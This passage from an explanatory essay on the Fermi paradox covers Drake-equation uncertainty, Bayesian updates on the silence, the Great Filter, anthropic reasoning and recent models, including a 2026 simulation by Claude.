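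David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that settlement would reduce the risk soon enough, because a society could die out in the centuries before its settlements could survive without the home planet. His objection concerns the odds of becoming a spacefaring civilisation, not of remaining one.

Jordan Stone, who led the vacuum survey, raised a more serious problem in a 2025 essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. If some technology can destroy a whole galaxy, every independent settlement is another group that might use it, deliberately or by accident. Let x be the chance per year that a given settlement uses it. With n settlements, the common-cause hazard is at least n × x per year, and expected survival is at most 1/(n × x) years.

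Suppose, purely for illustration, that x is one in a trillion and that settlements found two new ones for every death:

| Settlements | Chance that separate deaths end the civilisation | Expected time until one destroys them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 trillion years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 billion years |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 33 billion years |
| 1 million | practically zero | 1 million years |
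| 1 billion | practically zero | 1,000 years |

A civilisation gets nearly all the safety of spreading out from its first few dozen settlements, but the danger keeps growing with each one it adds. Stone's argument depends on a weapon that a single settlement can build, that reaches everyone and that no neighbour can stop. If anyone can trigger vacuum decay, it is the only candidate that clearly qualifies, but more than half of the physicists Stone and colleagues surveyed thought that nobody ever could.

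## How far the silence supports rare intelligence

Known hazards seem unlikely to destroy a civilisation that has settled dozens of stars, but nobody knows how often civilisations arise or how many get that far. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued in 2018 that the silence looks paradoxical mainly because people leave this uncertainty out of their calculations.

### An average of 100 and a fair chance of none

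*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) starts with an invented example in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. People usually take the middle value, 0.1, for each, which gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be about 4 × 10^−44.

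Sandberg and colleagues instead used a computer to draw each factor at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average was still 100 civilisations, but only because a few draws gave very crowded galaxies. Half the draws gave an expected number below about nine. The expected number is about 51,000 if all nine factors are close to 0.2, but it falls to one if just two of them are 0.01 and the rest are 0.1.

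Scott Alexander makes the same point with a coin toss in *SSC Journal Club* (2018). If heads meant 10 billion alien civilisations and tails meant none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

### What the real ranges give

Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues drew a published value for each factor of the Drake equation and multiplied the values together. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the combinations gave an expected number below one, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the Galaxy.

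They then chose ranges of their own:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Earth-like planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those on which life starts | practically 0 to 1 |
| Share of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

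Sandberg and colleagues treat every power of ten within each range as equally likely, except for the origin of life, which they model as a chemical event with a rate per unit volume of suitable material per year. Life might start anywhere in an ocean or only in a thin film on hot rock, so the volume is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten. The rate is far more uncertain, because if life needs a long molecule to come together by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length. They therefore used a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

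The average estimate was 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, and the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

The origin of life accounts for nearly all of this. By a rough calculation, 47 of the 52 percentage points come from the half of the curve on which life starts less than once per planet. If life started on every suitable planet, the other ranges would leave only about a 9% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. The width of the curve matters most for the claim that we are alone in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of 5 powers of ten instead of 50, the chance of that would be only about 1%, but there would still be about a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

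### What the silence adds

The 52% is an estimate made before looking at the sky. By Bayes' rule, combinations of factors that predict many visible civilisations lose probability when astronomers find none. How much they lose depends on what counts as the observation:

| What we have not found | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 52% | 38% |
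| A civilisation among 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A galaxy-wide civilisation among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Settlers who have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The lack of signals from nearby stars is only weak evidence that intelligence is rare, because even a Galaxy with thousands of civilisations would probably have none so close. The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. Only Hart's argument, that a long-lived civilisation would have settled the Galaxy by now, makes it nearly certain that we are alone.

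Sandberg and colleagues allow that an observation can fail systematically, for instance if interstellar settlement is impossible for everyone. This weakens the last row considerably. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an inhabited Galaxy would look just as empty as ours. The 52% then rises to

0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.2) = 84%

At an even chance, it rises only to 68%.

### Objections to the calculation

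Some critics say that drawing numbers from other people's guesses only recycles bad guesses. Sandberg, who calls the exercise "armchair astrobiology", replies in a 2018 blog post, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that the guesses measure opinion, and that the opinions probably favour the existence of aliens because sceptics write fewer papers. If even these estimates leave a 30% chance that we are alone, the silence should not surprise anyone who accepts them. This is a good defence of the 30%, but the 52% depends on the researchers' own ranges.

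Others object that the factors may not be independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlations can change what we can infer from the silence. A gamma-ray burst, for example, could sterilise many neighbouring planets at once. Sandberg and colleagues tested bursts and the spread of life between stars, and found modest effects from both.

Evidence about the origin of life is a more serious problem for the 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Kipping's 2025 estimate, based on how early life appeared on Earth, gives odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets. If that is right, the probability that life is rare falls from 50% to about 7%, and the chance that we are alone falls to about 15%. However, the range used for the probability that life becomes intelligent, 0.001 to 1, is probably far too narrow. Sandberg thinks it could also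 span a hundred powers of ten, and says he and his co-authors kept it narrow partly to make the graphs readable. If intelligence had the same wide distribution as life, the chance that we are alone would rise back to about half.

These wide ranges reflect our ignorance, and the choice of range alone can determine the answer. The physicist Max Tegmark treated every power of ten as equally likely for the distance between neighbouring civilisations. If there are no others in our Galaxy, that distance is more than about 10^21 metres. The edge of the observable universe is only six powers of ten farther out, and infinitely many powers of ten lie beyond the edge, so he concluded that our nearest neighbours are probably too far away for us ever to see. His conclusion depends almost entirely on setting no upper limit to the distance.

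### Rare births or short visibility

Even if the silence is real, it bears only on the birth rate multiplied by the visible lifetime. Take three possible Galaxies:

| Hypothesis | Mean number visible | Chance of silence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common births, long visibility | 1,000 | practically zero | 50% | practically zero |
| Common births, short visibility | 0.3 | 74% | 25% | 50% |
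| Rare births, long visibility | 0.3 | 74% | 25% | 50% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of silence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The silence rules out the crowded Galaxy and raises "rare births" and "short visibility" from 25% to 50% each, so it supports both equally. If we had started out thinking short visibility three times as likely as rare births, we would still think so afterwards.

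The silence could help distinguish rare births from short visibility if the two hypotheses predicted different numbers of visible civilisations. If short visibility meant 3 million years rather than 300,000, three civilisations would be visible on average, the chance of silence would be 5%, and the silence would favour rare births by about 15 to 1. Poor searches weaken even the case against the crowded Galaxy. If searches would have caught only one visible civilisation in a thousand, the probability of that hypothesis would be 27%, and the other two would be at about 37% each.

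Looking for remains would be a better test. About 10,000 civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy over 10 billion years if births are common, and about three if they are rare. Suppose each had one chance in a thousand of leaving something durable that a thorough search of the Solar System would find. The chance of finding nothing would be about one in 22,000 with common births and 99.7% with rare ones.

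### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson treats all these possibilities as steps in one chain from dead matter to a lasting civilisation that spreads visibly. He argues that at least one step must almost always fail, or we would see signs of such civilisations. He called whatever blocks the way the Great Filter. Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) gives one version of the steps: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals, a society like ours, and expansion across space.

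The silence limits only the chance of getting through the whole chain of steps, and we can't tell from it which steps are hard. If the hard ones are behind us, we were lucky and our future is open, but if they are ahead, we will probably fail as everyone else has. Hanson therefore concluded that evidence that life evolved easily to our stage makes our prospects worse.

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one step is nearly impossible and that five candidates are equally likely: the origin of life, complex cells, clever animals, cumulative technology, and a step after our present stage. Each discovery below rules out one or more of these candidates, and the eliminations are cumulative.

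| Evidence | Candidates it removes | Chance that the filter is ahead of us |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| Problem-solving evolved separately in birds, mammals and octopuses | Clever animals | 25% |
| Microbes on Mars unrelated to life on Earth | Origin of life | 33% |
| Traces of an earlier industry on Earth | Cumulative technology | 50% |
| Ruins of an unrelated civilisation | Complex cells | practically certain |

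We already have the evidence in the second row. Bostrom (2008) had the third row in mind when he hoped, in *Where Are They?*, that searches for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. As Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* summarises his argument, if life began twice in one planetary system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy. Microbes found on Mars would count as a second origin only if they were unrelated to life on Earth, because meteorites can carry rock between the two planets.

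Sandberg and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. When they updated on the silence, the median share of planets on which life starts fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of civilisations fell by a factor of about two at most. Silence requires the product of these factors to be small, and nearly all of the reduction falls on the factor that could already have been tiny. The result reverses if the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks below about seven powers of ten, so evidence that life and intelligence arise easily would make Hanson's worry much stronger.

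The longer civilisations stay visible, the fewer can have arisen without our seeing one, so evidence of long lifetimes would strengthen the case for rare intelligence. If civilisations almost never die out once they have a few dozen settlements, or if their abandoned swarms stay visible for 100 million years, civilisations must arise very rarely and the filter is probably behind us. A filter ahead of us would then have to stop nearly every civilisation in the few centuries before settlement begins.

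Dougan suggests that civilisations shrink because prosperous people have fewer children. He projects that if women averaged 1.35 children each in the long run, fewer than 10,000 people would be left by about the year 3000. But the decline would have to include everyone. If a group of 100 million kept growing by 1% a year while the rest of the population shrank, it would number about 14 billion after 500 years. Dougan also thinks that machines would stop working once their makers had gone, and this would have to happen in every civilisation.

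### Reasoning from our own existence

None of these percentages takes account of the fact that we exist to work them out. Philosophers disagree about how to include it, and two rules dominate the discussion. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption, the rule that would reverse the hard-steps conclusion, also weights possible universes by their number of observers. Three imaginary Galaxies that were equally plausible to begin with would get these relative weights:

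| Possible Galaxy | Self-sampling only | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Only us | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 young civilisations like ours | 1 | 1,000 |
| Us, and unseen settlers who outnumber us 1,000 to 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

Self-sampling counts against the third Galaxy because almost everyone there is a settler and we aren't. It is neutral about the second, since everyone there is in much the same position as we are. Self-indication strongly favours the second Galaxy. In an example from a reader's comment under *SSC Journal Club*, half of all possible universes with life have one civilisation, 40% have ten, 9% have a thousand and 1% have a million. Weighting these probabilities by the number of civilisations lowers the chance of being alone from 50% to about one in 20,000.

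Kipping applied both rules to his model of expansions that spread between galaxies and prevent new observers from arising wherever they go. If we know only that we live in an unfilled region, then under self-sampling we learn almost nothing about how much of the universe is filled, because all observers like us would live in the gaps even if 99.9% of it were filled. On this view, Hart and Tipler cannot infer much from our presence here alone.

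Self-indication does favour a particular answer. Let x be the average number of expansions that should have reached a given galaxy by now. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to x, and the share of galaxies still open to them is exp(−x), so

number of civilisations like ours ∝ x × exp(−x)

This is largest at x = 1, when 63% of galaxies are filled. It is about 37 times smaller at x = 0.01, because few civilisations arise, and about 800 times smaller at x = 10, because few empty galaxies are left. Self-indication therefore suggests that we live while the universe is filling up, with other civilisations around and less time left than we might hope.

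Kipping argues that, unless something suppresses observers, self-indication would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which we don't see. He takes this as tacit support for expansions that suppress observers, though he grants that other mechanisms are possible. The support is weak, because searches have examined so little that a universe crowded with quiet civilisations would also fit what we see.

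### Crowded or empty

Kipping and Geraint Lewis reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2025 without using self-indication. They argued that the universe is probably either nearly full of civilisations or nearly empty, because a half-filled universe would be a coincidence, as it is in Kipping's expansion model. If x in that model could lie anywhere within 20 powers of ten, with each equally likely, the chance that between 10% and 90% of galaxies are filled is only about 7%. Since our surroundings don't look crowded, this suggests that the universe is nearly empty.

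Kipping says the argument does not transfer directly to expansions that suppress observers. The 2025 argument assumes that a full universe has observers everywhere. In his newer model, a full universe has hardly any observers like us, so we could not expect to find ourselves in one. Self-indication, which weights the same 20 powers of ten by the number of civilisations like ours, raises the chance that between 10% and 90% of galaxies are filled from about 7% to 80%. Kipping concludes that nobody has a definitive theory of how to reason from our own existence. Until someone does, the two figures are equally defensible.

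### Two models from late 2026

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, ask the narrower question of how likely it is that we would have received a signal by now. In their model, a planet moves at random between the stages of no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants can send and receive signals between stars. Setbacks can return it to an earlier stage. Humans have been listening for about 65 years, and the model counts a contact if a signal arrived in that time from any of the roughly 2 million stars within 500 light years.

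In one example based on Earth's history, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average, and a species has a 10% chance of dying out when its intelligent stage or its Space Age ends. These assumptions give a 23% chance of contact. If the chance of dying out is 1% instead, most species rebuild their lost technology repeatedly, and contact could be close to certain.

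Spahn and Teufl then tried several values for the share of stars with habitable planets, drawing the other inputs at random 100,000 times for each. The median chance of contact was below 21% overall, and below 3.4% when planets took about as long as Earth to reach a Space Age. They conclude that the Fermi paradox is probably not a paradox if Earth is typical.

This is a good reason not to read much into radio silence, since we learn almost nothing when a test with a 3.4% chance of success fails. The low chance isn't evidence that intelligence is rare, because the model assumes that civilisations are visible only briefly. The average Space Age never exceeds 10,000 years in any of the random draws, but a few long-lived civilisations could raise it far above that, as in Sagan's estimate. The model also leaves out settlement, the basis of Hart's argument.

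In October 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did a broader analysis for Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Claude's *Where is everybody?* (2026), which shares its title with Jones's history of the Fermi lunch, simulated 2 million universes with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Claude compared the simulated universes with the timing of life on Earth and with the fact that we have seen no settlers here, no galaxy whose starlight someone is harvesting, and no radio signal in 60 years.

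| Explanation | Before the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|
| We are alone in the Galaxy, with nobody on the way from another | 47% | 73% |
| Others arose but never kept spreading | 10% | 16% |
| Someone spread, but is far away, unnoticed or hiding | 7% | 11% |
| Someone has obviously settled the Galaxy | 36% | under 1% |

The evidence ruled out obvious settlement and left the other explanations in almost the same proportions as before, as in the example with three Galaxies. Rescaling those alone raises 47% to 73%. Sandberg and colleagues started from a similar figure, 52%, and reached 99.6%. Their result is higher mainly because they gave an inhabited Galaxy almost no chance of looking empty. Claude's analysis kept about a third of the probability on other civilisations, partly because Claude gave a 15% chance to a barrier that stops every civilisation from spreading, including ours.

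Claude's starting assumptions lean towards the view that we are alone in the Galaxy. When it reran the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions, the typical chance that we are alone was 56%, and 90% of the results lay between 26% and 78%. The assumptions behind other well-known views gave chances from 13% to 94%.

Claude reached the 73% without drawing any conclusion from our own existence. If we instead reason as though we were picked at random from everyone in every civilisation, it falls to 54%, and the chance that others exist but never spread rises to 45%. That chance probably rises because a universal barrier to spreading would keep every civilisation small, so people on a single planet would be typical. Applying self-indication changed Claude's result more than any other assumption, lowering the chance that we are alone to below 1%.
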